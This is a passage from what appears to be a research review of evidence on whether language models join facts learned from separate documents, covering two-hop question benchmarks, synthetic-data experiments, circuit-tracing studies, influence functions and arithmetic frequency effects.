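| Database entries with the bridge | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Database entries with and without the bridge | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Sentences with and without the bridge | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Sentences and database entries, each with and without the bridge | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| All of these formats | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The last column is the main evidence for the view. None of the nine formats raised two-hop accuracy above 0.02 for people whom the composed statements left out. Missing facts cannot be the whole explanation, because with the first format the model recalled 97% of single facts about these people. Recall fell as low as 37% in other formats, probably because composed statements took up 70% of the training mix, leaving less room for biographies. But even when the model could recall both single facts, it answered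 essentially none of the two-hop questions about these people correctly. A model with a Llama-style design gave the same result. Without any added text, GPT-2 models of up to 774 million parameters scored no better on these people than the smallest one did.

The high scores in the composed half don't necessarily show inference. The researchers kept questions about the test people out of fine-tuning but left composed statements about them in the pretraining text. A model that has read that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford can recall that sentence when asked where his friend was born, without inferring anything or knowing that the friend is Delia Crane. The three-hop results also suggest recall. The training text contained no three-hop statements, and three-hop accuracy stayed at 0.01 or 0.02 for everyone, including people in the composed half.

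Another result suggests the same thing. With the best format, the model answered 76% of two-hop questions about the test people, but only 60% of those for which it knew both single facts. If the two figures cover the same questions, the model did better when it was missing a fact than when it had both, which fits recalling composed statements better than combining facts. But the paper's scores for single facts are hard to reconcile (0.99 on average for these people, but 0.60 for naming a friend), so this comparison may not be reliable. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the composed statements probably taught the model associations about particular people and not a reusable method.

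The statements that name the bridge are also hard to reconcile with a simple account based on co-occurrence. "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" puts the head, bridge and answer in one short sentence, yet such sentences, used alone, left two-hop accuracy at 0.02. One likely reason is that the model can predict "Ashford" from "Delia Crane" without connecting it to Marcus. When the sentence leaves her out, the model has to predict "Ashford" from Marcus and the word "friend", so it has to learn the connection. Two-hop accuracy seems to depend on whether the text makes the model predict the answer from the head, which a count of shared documents does not measure.

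This is hard to reconcile with the same-document result for Russ and Hay, where accuracy rose above chance even though the text named the bridge. Llama 3 8B is about 65 times as large as the model trained on synthetic people, and it had already learned from a vast amount of ordinary text. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, but neither study tested them.

Karmim and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and that they tried only one mixing ratio for each format and two kinds of relation, friends and enemies. They argue that larger models would not help, because no number of parameters can supply a missing training signal, and they cite earlier work that found a gap in models of up to 175 billion parameters. That gap may be only partial, since the large models that Detkov and colleagues tested answered at least 37% of two-hop questions from memory. This result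 does not refute the view, because some of the heads and answers may have appeared together in training documents, but it does show that scores near zero on synthetic people are a poor estimate of how large models perform on natural facts. Karmim and colleagues also leave open whether related facts that happen to appear together in long natural documents could substitute for composed statements.

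### Word pairs in image captions

Image-text models provide evidence about naturally occurring pairs, because some of their training captions are public. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) studied CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. They counted how often pairs of words appear together in the 400 million captions of LAION-400M, a public dataset, and converted the counts to pointwise mutual information (PMI) so that common words don't dominate.

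Researchers used an image generator to make 200,000 pictures, each showing a target object with a second thing. Some of the pairs were common in the captions used to train a CLIP model, and others never appeared together there. The model then had to name the target object, and it was worse at recognizing the same object when the second thing rarely appeared with it in the captions. Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things appear together than chance would predict. Accuracy was 14 points higher on the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest.

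Unusual pairs might produce worse pictures, since image generators also learn from captioned images. Qu and Xie partly addressed this with a second test, in which they pasted a small picture of another object into ordinary photographs, covering at most a tenth of each image. The correlation with PMI was weaker, at 0.75, but the gap was still 10 points. Training CLIP further on similarly edited photographs reduced the gap to one point on new edited photographs but barely reduced it on the generated pictures, so the model had not become generally better at handling unfamiliar combinations.

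The effect also carried over to LLaVA, a model that uses CLIP to answer questions about images. Its accuracy correlated with PMI at 0.70 on one set of questions and 0.62 on another. LLaVA also tended to answer "yes" to questions about things that often appear together, whatever the image showed. The gap on the generated pictures was only slightly smaller in larger versions of CLIP, falling from 14.8 points in the smallest to 13.4 in the largest.

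This is good evidence that models trained on natural data depend on which things appeared together, even when each thing is common. It is weaker evidence for the first view, because recognizing a broom next to an unexpected object doesn't require joining two facts through a bridge. The effect is also smaller, since co-occurrence shifts CLIP's accuracy by degrees but isn't required for success. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points lower on rare pairs, whereas models answered almost no questions about synthetic people correctly when training lacked composed statements.

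### Facts and the positions they appear in

The experiment with synthetic people compared people who appeared in composed statements with people who appeared in none, so it can't show what the composed statements need to contain. They might have to combine the exact two facts in a question, or it might be enough for each fact to appear in some composed statement.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) separated these possibilities in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*. They trained very small models on up to 250,000 fictional profiles, with questions about each individual fact and about many two-hop combinations. The models could answer particular two-hop questions that had been left out of training, but they failed when training had left out every two-hop question that used a certain fact in a certain position, even though they had learned that fact by itself.

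Suppose that Bob's mother is Ann and the question is "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" The model needs practice using the fact about Bob's mother as a first hop, for example from "Who is Bob's mother's best friend?" It also needs practice using the fact about Ann's boss as a second hop. If Ann is Carl's sister, "Who is Carl's sister's boss?" would provide it. No training text has to mention Bob together with Ann's boss. On these results, each fact must have been combined with some other fact in training, and a count of documents that mention both Bob and Ann's boss would not show whether that had happened.

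Johnston and colleagues think models need both kinds of practice because they store each fact twice, once for use as a first hop and once for use as a second. They tested this by estimating how much information models of different sizes had stored. With 1,000 people and 17 relationships each, specifying one person takes about 10 bits, so storing every relationship once takes about 170,000 bits. Storing them all twice takes 340,000, and memorizing the answer to every two-hop question separately takes about 2.9 million. The models' capacity best matched double storage when they answered without a chain of thought, and was closer to single storage when they used one. The researchers don't consider this conclusive, partly because their models held somewhat less information per parameter than earlier work had found.

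Other experiments suggest that the requirement is stricter for the second hop. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained a small model on facts made of abstract symbols. After long training, it could use a fact it had seen only by itself as a first hop, but not as a second hop. When the researchers removed a few facts from the second position in all training questions, the model failed on questions that needed them there, even though it had seen them as first hops. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same asymmetry, but a model design that reuses the same layers overcame it, so the training data is not the only cause. Johnston and colleagues, by contrast, did not find that models could use facts seen only by themselves as first hops.

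The result for Nadia and Scala makes more sense if first hops are easier. Nadia's favourite language was a new fact, but it was only needed as the first hop, and the second hop, the creator of Scala, was an old fact that may well have appeared as a second hop in ordinary text. The synthetic people left out of composed statements lacked this advantage because no fact about them had appeared as a second hop in training.

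Even this weaker requirement has an exception. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained a small model on symbolic facts, of which 95% also appeared in composed examples and 5% appeared only by themselves. Normally, such a model almost never combines facts from the 5% correctly. The researchers then showed the model every fact again in another format, where a meaningless placeholder shifted the fact to the position of a second hop. They added no new composed examples, but after long training the model combined the facts in the 5% correctly too.

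To succeed, the model had to learn how to combine facts from some composed examples, and it had to see the remaining facts in a format that linked them to those examples. When Venuto and Venuto used the extra format for the 5% alone, the model failed on those facts, and when they removed all composed examples, it failed on everything. But training never had to combine the facts in the 5% with anything, so Karmim and colleagues' conclusion that composed exposure is necessary is too strong as a general rule. Ordinary documents contain no such placeholders, and Venuto and Venuto did not test whether varied natural sentences could have a similar effect.

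## The view that models can join facts they met apart

According to the second view, a model can connect two facts from separate documents if it has learned each one well and in a usable form. Invented facts would then be a poor test, because a model sees each one in few contexts. The model that Balesni and colleagues trained did better when one of the two facts was real. A stronger test would use two real facts and check that no training document could have taught the model the answer directly.

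### A question set without shared documents

Yang and colleagues built their question set, SOCRATES, for this purpose. They drew on Wikidata for 11 kinds of first fact, such as a person's year of birth, and 10 kinds of second fact, such as the winner of a given year's Nobel Prize in Literature. The bridge between the two facts was always a year, country, university or city. They avoided facts that change, such as who runs a company, because models' training data have different cutoff dates.

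Next, they removed questions whose head entity and answer had some other obvious link. In a question about the Nobel laureate of someone's birth year, for example, the laureate could not come from the same country as that person. When the bridge was a country, they asked two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, to guess it from the head entity's name alone, and dropped the question if either guessed correctly. This removed the University of Washington, whose name suggests its country and often appears near "The Star-Spangled Banner", but kept heads such as Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel.

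About 100,000 questions remained. The researchers then searched 4.8 billion public documents and removed every question whose head and answer appeared together in any document, which left about 32,000. Most of these had a year as the bridge, so the researchers kept only a sample of that type. The final set contains 7,232 questions.

| Bridge | Questions | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 | Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year this person was born? |
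| Country | 166 | What is the national anthem of the country where this university is located? |
| University | 58 | Who founded the university where this person studied? |
| City | 33 | In which year did this person's birth city host the Eurovision Song Contest? |

The imbalance shows how hard it is to find real-world facts that don't appear together in any document. Few country questions passed the search because pages about a person or a university often mention other things about the same country. Questions about who won a Nobel Prize in the year an unrelated person was born passed more often because hardly anyone writes about the two together.

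A final filter depended on the model being tested. One example outside the set concerns Turid Balke, a Norwegian actress born in 1921, the year of Albert Einstein's Nobel Prize. Qwen 2 72B, an open model, correctly named Einstein as the physics laureate of Balke's birth year. But it also named Einstein when the prompt mentioned neither a person nor a year, so its correct answer was not evidence of inference. The researchers excluded such cases, as well as those in which the model listed several candidates or wrote the bridge before the answer.

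### What the models of 2024 could do

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models from nine families and told the instruction-tuned ones to fill in a blank without explaining. Even the best latent composability scores were low, at 8.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (434 correct answers) and 7.6% for GPT-4o (438). With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's score rose to 92.8%, so it could nearly always connect the facts when it wrote out the steps.

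Scores varied greatly with the type of bridge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% and GPT-4o scored 84.5% when the bridge was a country, but they scored 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year. The overall scores mostly reflect the year questions, which make up 96% of the set. A set made up mostly of country questions would have made the same models look very good at latent inference.

These results are for the leading models of 2024. In later tests, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that newer models answer many more two-hop questions without writing out their reasoning.

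That check matters a great deal. When Yang and colleagues tested models on a second question set with nearly the same mix of questions but none of the protections against shortcuts, the average score was about three times as high. The comparison also dropped the rules against guessing and writing the bridge first, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from shared documents alone.

They also examined Compositional Celebrities, an earlier question set about the birthplaces and birth years of famous people. For 85.3% of its 8,693 questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document of Dolma, the public corpus used to train OLMo. The share was 100% for questions about the capital of a celebrity's birth country, but only about 21% for questions about that country's name in Urdu.

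Some matches are not useful shortcuts. The share was also 100% for questions about the rounded latitude of the birth country, but those answers are short numbers that could appear on almost any long page. The search also missed some pairs, because the researchers used only one corpus and did not include every alias. Either way, a correct answer about a celebrity's birth country and its capital is weak evidence of latent inference.

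### Why countries made better bridges

The high score for countries is the best behavioural evidence for the second view, but it rests on at most 166 questions per model, and fewer after the researchers removed guesses and unknown facts. Chance can't explain the gap, since a model with a true success rate of 7% would almost never get 80% right, even on 30 questions. The similarity of the questions is a bigger problem, since 123 of the 166 ask for a national anthem and 36 for a country's numeric code in an international standard. The result mostly shows that models can name the anthem of the country where a university is located.

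In one such inference, again from outside the set, Qwen 2 72B correctly gave "Nokor Reach" as the anthem of the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics is located (Cambodia). But when the researchers asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Nyenrode Business University was founded, the model named Albert Camus instead of Hermann Hesse. It answered correctly when they asked separately for the founding year, 1946, and for the 1946 laureate.

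Yang and colleagues conjecture that models more often learn facts about countries together or in composed form, though they note that nobody has tested this for pretraining. The conjecture is plausible because ordinary text constantly treats a place as part of its country. A page about a Cambodian university might mention fees in riel, courses in Khmer or a visit by the king, each of which combines the university's location with another fact about Cambodia. Text about a person rarely uses their birth year in this way.

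If the conjecture is right, the country result supports the second view less than it appears to. It would still count against the strict claim that the two facts in a question must have appeared together. But it would fit the looser requirement that Johnston and colleagues found, that training must have combined each fact with some other fact. SOCRATES can't separate these possibilities, because its filter checks only whether the head appears with the answer. It does not check whether training combined the university with Cambodia's currency, or a different Cambodian institution with the anthem.

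The researchers did find a difference between countries and years inside Mistral 7B, a small open model. They took the model's internal state at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" and inserted it into another prompt, which led the model to describe whatever the state represented. If the model then wrote "1984", the original state must have contained the year. This method recovered countries more often than years, so many year questions may fail at the first hop, before the model has anything to look up.

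### Documents that a search can miss

A shortcut could still explain the high country scores if the models had trained on documents that the search missed. The first possibility is that a document used an alias Wikidata doesn't list. But Wikidata lists many aliases, sometimes too many. Its aliases for the golfer Jack Nicklaus include "Bear", so a page that mentioned a bear and a person in the question would have been enough to remove the question. Such errors made the researchers discard many usable questions, but they don't create hidden shortcuts.

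Translations are harder to rule out. The alias lists include some foreign names, such as "Baile Átha Cliath" for Dublin and "Camboya" for Cambodia, but the published examples are all in the Latin alphabet. The search could therefore miss a page that gives both the university's name and the anthem's title in Khmer script.

A page in another language that mentions both facts could affect answers in English. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, handles different languages partly through the same internal representations, so an association learned in one language might be available in another. Nobody has repeated the search in other languages, so it is unknown how often this happens for obscure universities and their countries' national anthems.

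Developers have not disclosed some training data, so Yang and colleagues used Google Search, which they estimate covers about 400 billion documents, to remove more of the country questions. Only five models had at least 30 usable questions left. Their scores fell by an average of 3% in relative terms, which would take a score of 80% to about 78%. If most of the correct answers had come from overlooked web pages, the scores should have fallen much further.

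Google does not cover everything a developer might use, such as private archives or text generated from a database of facts. Yang and colleagues argue that the models probably did not train on such generated text, because they scored very low without a chain of thought and very high with one. That is a good argument for the year questions but not for the country questions, where the models scored high without a chain of thought, as we would expect if they had trained on such text.

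### A model whose training text is public

OLMo 7B avoids the problem of undisclosed data because its training sequences are public. Its developers also released 557 copies of the model saved during training, one every thousand steps. Yang and colleagues indexed all the sequences and selected questions whose head entity and answer never appeared in the same sequence. This also rules out pairs that appeared together only because separate documents were packed into one sequence.

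They then put the questions to every saved copy of the model. They excluded any question that the model seemed to be guessing at any point in training, and kept those where it had answered each single-fact question correctly at some point. This left 110 questions. The model answered 13 of them (11.8%) correctly at some point, and in 12 of the 13 it did so only after learning both single facts. In the case they traced in detail, the model repeatedly saw the head with the bridge and the bridge with the answer, then learned the two single facts, and later began to answer the two-hop question.

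This is the most direct evidence that a model can join natural facts without having seen the two ends together. The rate is well above the 1% to 2% that Karmim and colleagues found for synthetic people left out of composed statements, though their model was far smaller. The rate may still be modest partly because of OLMo's size, since the 8-billion-parameter models in *Physics of Language Models* also struggled with two-hop questions.

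But 13 successes is a small number, and the test was lenient. A question counted as a success if the model answered it correctly at any point in training, which gave the model hundreds of chances to get it right by luck. The order of learning is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the model learned most of the single facts early, a lucky answer at a random later point would usually come after both facts too. Like SOCRATES, the analysis did not check whether training had combined either fact with others. It shows that the two ends need not share a document, but not that training on isolated facts is enough.

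### Finding the bridge inside a model

Researchers can also test for a shortcut by looking inside the model while it answers. If the model is working through the bridge, they should be able to find the bridge there, and changing the bridge should change the answer. This test does not require a complete search of the training data.

Early results were mixed. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They found strong evidence that models internally recalled the bridge (here, Stevie Wonder), but only moderate evidence that the models then used it to identify the mother. For some types of question, models used the full two-step path in more than 80% of prompts.

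Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the steps in much more detail. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The substitute is made up of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable concept. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the final answer. They drew the results as a network, removed the weak connections and grouped features with similar meanings.

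Researchers gave a language model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that make the model name a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital features activated features that make it write "Austin". Alongside this two-step circuit, the researchers found a shortcut that leads to "Austin" without going through Texas.

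The network describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it by changing the same features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model wrote something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

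Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents, so the circuit does not show that the model learned its facts separately. In the replacement experiment, however, the model can't have been recalling a stored answer to the altered question, because no ordinary document teaches that Sacramento is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its second step must be able to find the capital of whichever state it is given. This resembles what Zhang and Chen call general composition, in which a model recalls two facts in turn using the same computations for every entity.

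Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. One such example proves that a two-step circuit can exist, but it is little evidence of how common such circuits are.

Later work has made the finding much more secure, at least for capitals. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reported both the Texas step and the shortcut in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Arora, Wu and colleagues found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B without training a substitute model, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They identified 23 neurons in six groups that matched those in Claude. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named other states' capitals.

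Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, extended the test to 100 questions, half about US states and half about countries. GPT-5 mini labelled and grouped the features of Gemma-2-2B, and its groups included one for the bridge in 97 cases. Human reviewers found bridge features in two more. GPT-5 mini was given the question, which may have biased it towards finding the expected group, but the researchers also tested the groups directly and found that suppressing them made the right answer less likely, while amplifying them made it more likely.

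Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, studied Gemma-3-4B with a different tool, the Jacobian lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced this lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to identify words that a model is poised to use later, even if it isn't about to write them. At the word "Dallas", the Jacobian lens could typically detect the state by layer 7 of 34. The logit lens, an older tool that shows what the model would write next if it stopped at a given layer, did not detect the state until layer 22.

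Zahedi and colleagues then replaced the model's internal representation of the state at that word with that of another state, such as California for Texas. The model gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. The same edit worked in 98% of pairs for cities and capitals around the world, while random edits of the same size never worked. They included only questions that the model had answered correctly (25 of 46 for the United States and 30 of 51 for the rest of the world), so the results describe how the model reaches correct answers, not how often it does.

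They also found that a model can represent a bridge without using it. Texas is detectable again at the last word of the prompt, but replacing the state there produced the new state's capital in at most 8% of US pairs. For the Dallas question, the model wrote "California" instead of a capital. Detecting a bridge is therefore weaker evidence that the model uses it than changing the bridge and observing a different answer.

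### Two routes to the same answer

A two-step circuit and a shortcut can coexist because training strengthens any route that makes the next token more likely, and learning one does not require the model to lose the other. Both can also contribute to the same answer, because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the score of every possible next token. Suppose the shortcut adds 2 to the score for "Austin", the two-step route adds 3, and "Houston" has a score of 4. Neither route alone would put "Austin" ahead, but together they give it a score of 5, so the model answers correctly.

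This pattern seems to be common. *Applying Network Motif Analysis to Transformer Attribution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined 99 networks like the one for Dallas, from several kinds of task. In every network, one feature influenced another both directly and through a third more often than in comparable random networks.

How much a model relies on combining facts rather than on a memorized link can vary with the question. In *MicroLens*, at the last word of the prompt, the state appeared at an earlier layer than the capital for 92% of US questions, as expected if the model first identifies the state and then its capital. For questions about the rest of the world, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country, or earlier, in 77% of cases. Zahedi and colleagues note that a memorized link from city to capital would produce this pattern.

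Yet their edits suggest that the country still matters. Replacing the country changed the answer in 98% of the world pairs, while replacing the city changed it in only 85%. If the model relied mainly on a direct link from the city to the answer, replacing the city should have been more effective. Perhaps the model had already taken both steps before it reached the last word. But the country edit inserted the new country at four times the strength of the old one, which could have overridden a direct link that normally decides the answer. The result shows that the two-step route works, but not how much the model usually depends on it.

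Khandelwal and Pavlick compared routes to an answer across a wider range of tasks, including facts, arithmetic and translation, in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025). They gave Llama 3 3B ten examples of each task, followed by a new case, and used the logit lens to look for the bridge, or intermediate answer. When the task was to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite usually appeared before the Spanish word. The director's name almost never appeared when the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, even if it answered correctly. Across the tasks, 82% of cases showed either a clear trace of the bridge or hardly any trace.

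They could largely predict the route from how the model represents words. A model stores each word as a list of numbers, or vector. For some tasks, adding the same vector to every input gives a good approximation of the answer:

answer ≈ input + shift

The trace of the bridge was weaker in tasks where a single shift worked better, and this relationship explained 65% of the variation between tasks. Accuracy was only weakly related to the route the model took, so a correct answer is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

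These figures may understate how often the model uses the bridge. The prompts gave only pairs, such as a film and a year, without mentioning the director, whereas questions like those in SOCRATES describe the bridge. The logit lens can also fail to detect a bridge, as it did for Texas in the earlier layers of Gemma. However, Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second decoding method and by intervening in the model, so the direct route is unlikely to be just an artefact of the logit lens.

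How often terms appear in the same documents may help explain when such direct routes form. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined single facts in OLMo 1B and GPT-J, an older open model. It found that a model is more likely to represent a relation in a simple linear form, close to the shift described above, when the relation's subjects and objects often appear together in the training data. Once their average co-occurrence count passed a threshold, this form was very likely to appear, even early in training.

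Neither study tested whether the same is true of the head and the answer in a two-hop question. If it is, the more often the two appear in the same document, the more a model would rely on a shortcut instead of the two-step route. The number of documents that mention both would then help predict how a model reaches the answer, but a model might still reach it even if that number were zero.

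## The view that pretraining teaches general procedures

The slope of a line through two points is the difference in height divided by the horizontal distance. Many web pages explain this, but probably none of them works out the slope between (31, 47) and (38, 152). A model that correctly answers 15 has most likely learned the method and applied it to new numbers.

According to the third view, models generally reason by using methods they learned in pretraining. Pretraining text contains many demonstrations of each method, with different names and numbers, and a model learns the method from all of them together. Whether two particular names appeared in the same document therefore matters little, and how often the training text showed the method in use matters much more. For two-hop questions, the method is to look up one fact and use the result to look up another.

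### The documents behind worked solutions

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training text that influenced models' answers to factual questions and maths problems. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They scored the text using influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if one training example counted for less. Scoring all the pretraining data for one question takes about as much computing as pretraining, so they scored a sample of 5 million passages, each 512 tokens long.

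Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and calculated slopes. The larger one calculated the same slopes and solved linear equations. Both models wrote out their steps, and the researchers measured influence on the whole written solution.

A passage that strongly influenced one slope solution tended to influence the others too, even though every question used different numbers. Ruis and colleagues found this pattern in three of the four combinations of model and task, and it was strongest for slopes in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions and most pairs of different reasoning tasks showed no such correlation. Slope questions also look alike, which alone could have produced the correlation, but it mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated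 the analysis with similarly worded questions that required no reasoning. The formatting of the steps did seem to explain some of the correlation in the original questions.

The researchers then read the most influential passages. Pages that explain the calculation in code or mathematics appeared in the top 100 passages for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 passages 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, it appeared in the top 500 only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one.

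That last contrast is less striking than it looks, because the sample contained few of the answers. When Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample outside the top 500, they found a complete solution to only one of the 20 arithmetic questions, and just three individual steps for slopes and equations. The arithmetic steps are more informative, because passages with a step such as 7 − 4 = 3 existed for 13 of the 20 questions but did not rank highly. We would expect them to rank highly if the model were looking up each step.

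Individual passages also had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, and their total influence varied less between reasoning questions. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models draw on a broad set of documents when they reason. But in the larger model, the top passages accounted for a bigger share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. The researchers warn that this contrary result may be noise, since the top passage for the most extreme question had nothing to do with the prompt.

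The researchers acknowledge that the models may instead depend on documents so rare that the sample missed them. They think this is unlikely for subtracting and multiplying small numbers, and the passages that ranked highly were plainly relevant. However, Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the study did not explicitly verify that high-scoring passages have the properties that matter for the output.

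The bigger limitation for this report is that the models wrote out their reasoning. A model can learn from thousands of demonstrations how to write a solution step by step without learning to do those steps internally. The influence scores also ignored the weights used in attention, which transformers rely on to carry information between tokens. So the study supports the third view for chain of thought but leaves open whether it holds for latent inference.

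### What happens without the demonstrations

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested the role of demonstrations by removing them. They trained a 152-million-parameter model from scratch on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples that listed the result of each step, the same kind of calculation in ordinary sentences, the same kind in computer code, and single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176.

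The training text included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test consisted of 200 problems in the missing order, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The model solved all 200, while models trained without arithmetic solved none. The model had learned something it could apply to a combination of steps that no training document contained.

The researchers then went back to an early copy of the model, which could solve only 17 of the problems, and continued training it without some of the text, removing the same amount each time.

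| Text removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Ordinary sentences | 144 |

Only the worked examples were essential. The sentences and code showed the same kind of calculation but could not replace them. This is partly because the worked examples used the same layout as the test, so removing them also removed practice at writing answers in the expected form. Even so, a model that had learned a fully general procedure from the other formats should have solved a few problems.

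Code was more useful earlier in training. In a separate experiment with smaller models, Lee and colleagues pretrained one model on code and another on web text, then briefly trained both on the same arithmetic data. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the other solved 26. Ruis and colleagues had also found that code was over-represented among the passages that most influenced reasoning, both the most helpful and the most harmful.

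Other researchers have removed the subject matter altogether from the first stage of training. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models that trained first on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms, which improved their later training on language, code or mathematics. Abstract sequences contain no people, places or dates, so the benefit cannot come from associations between names. But *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that particular types of abstract data improved particular skills, so a model apparently learns a collection of methods from such data rather than a single ability to reason.

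The choice of ordinary text matters too. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models of about 3.4 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text from different web corpora. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, scored 73.7%. A model trained on C4, a more general collection, scored 60.8%. Both corpora contained more than 99.9% of the distinct words in the test, so checking for missing words would not have predicted the difference. But word frequencies in FineWeb-Edu were also closer to those in the test, so the comparison doesn't show whether the higher score came from better explanations or more suitable vocabulary.

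### Common numbers and rare numbers

The best-known evidence against the idea that models learn general procedures comes from *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found that the multiplication accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, differed by more than 20 percentage points between the numbers 23 and 24. A model that has learned to multiply should do equally well with both.

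GPT-J's developers had published its training corpus, the Pile, so the researchers could count how often each number occurs there. They also counted pairs of numbers that occur within five words of each other, a much stricter condition than sharing a document. They then asked the model to multiply or add a number below 100 and a number from 1 to 50. To measure the effect of frequency, they sorted the numbers or pairs by count and subtracted the accuracy for the least frequent tenth from the accuracy for the most frequent tenth:

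gap = accuracy(top 10%) − accuracy(bottom 10%)

These are the results when the prompt included two solved examples, with gaps in percentage points.

| Task | Overall accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

The gaps for multiplication are very large. The last column is the most relevant to co-occurrence, because a model that had only memorized links between numbers and answers would do best on those that often appear together. Still, the frequency of a single number predicts accuracy almost as well. Sorting by pairs also divides the problems more finely, which by itself helps separate easy problems from hard ones.

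Razeghi and colleagues say explicitly that they are not making a causal claim. Small and round numbers are common in text and easier to multiply. A model with a real but unreliable method of multiplying would do better on 10 × 4 than on 87 × 43 however often it had seen either, and the study did not control for this. Even the less frequent numbers appeared millions of times, so none were rare in the ordinary sense.

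The gap also depends on how well the model does the task overall. When GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, it reached 100% accuracy with 16 examples in the prompt, and the gap disappeared. The smaller models in the study had smaller gaps on arithmetic because they got so little right. Frequency effects are therefore easiest to see in tasks that a model can partly do, and the lack of a gap on an easy test is weak evidence against them.

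*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, on common and rare versions of the same tasks. One task was decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. o1 did about equally well on a common cipher and a rare one when the hidden message was likely text, but it did better on the common cipher when the message was less likely.

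Later work on arithmetic has mostly examined how models go wrong. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add two random numbers of up to 100 digits each and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Most errors were ones a person might make with pencil and paper. The model either lined up the two numbers wrongly or made a mistake with a borderline carry, where the digits in a column add up to 9 or 10. These two mistakes made up 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5.

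The carrying mistakes looked random and independent of one another. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, its chance of getting all n of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 2% and ten borderline carries, that is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Alignment errors often depended on how the model divides a number into tokens. For instance, GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three and was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three.

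There are so many 20-digit numbers that a random pair has almost certainly never appeared in any training document. The models' correct answers must therefore come from a method, and their errors look like mistakes in carrying it out. This is strong evidence that models can learn procedures. However, some of these models reason before they reply, so the results don't show that they did the arithmetic without writing out the steps. Bie and colleagues did not measure how often individual digits or shorter groups of digits appear in training text.

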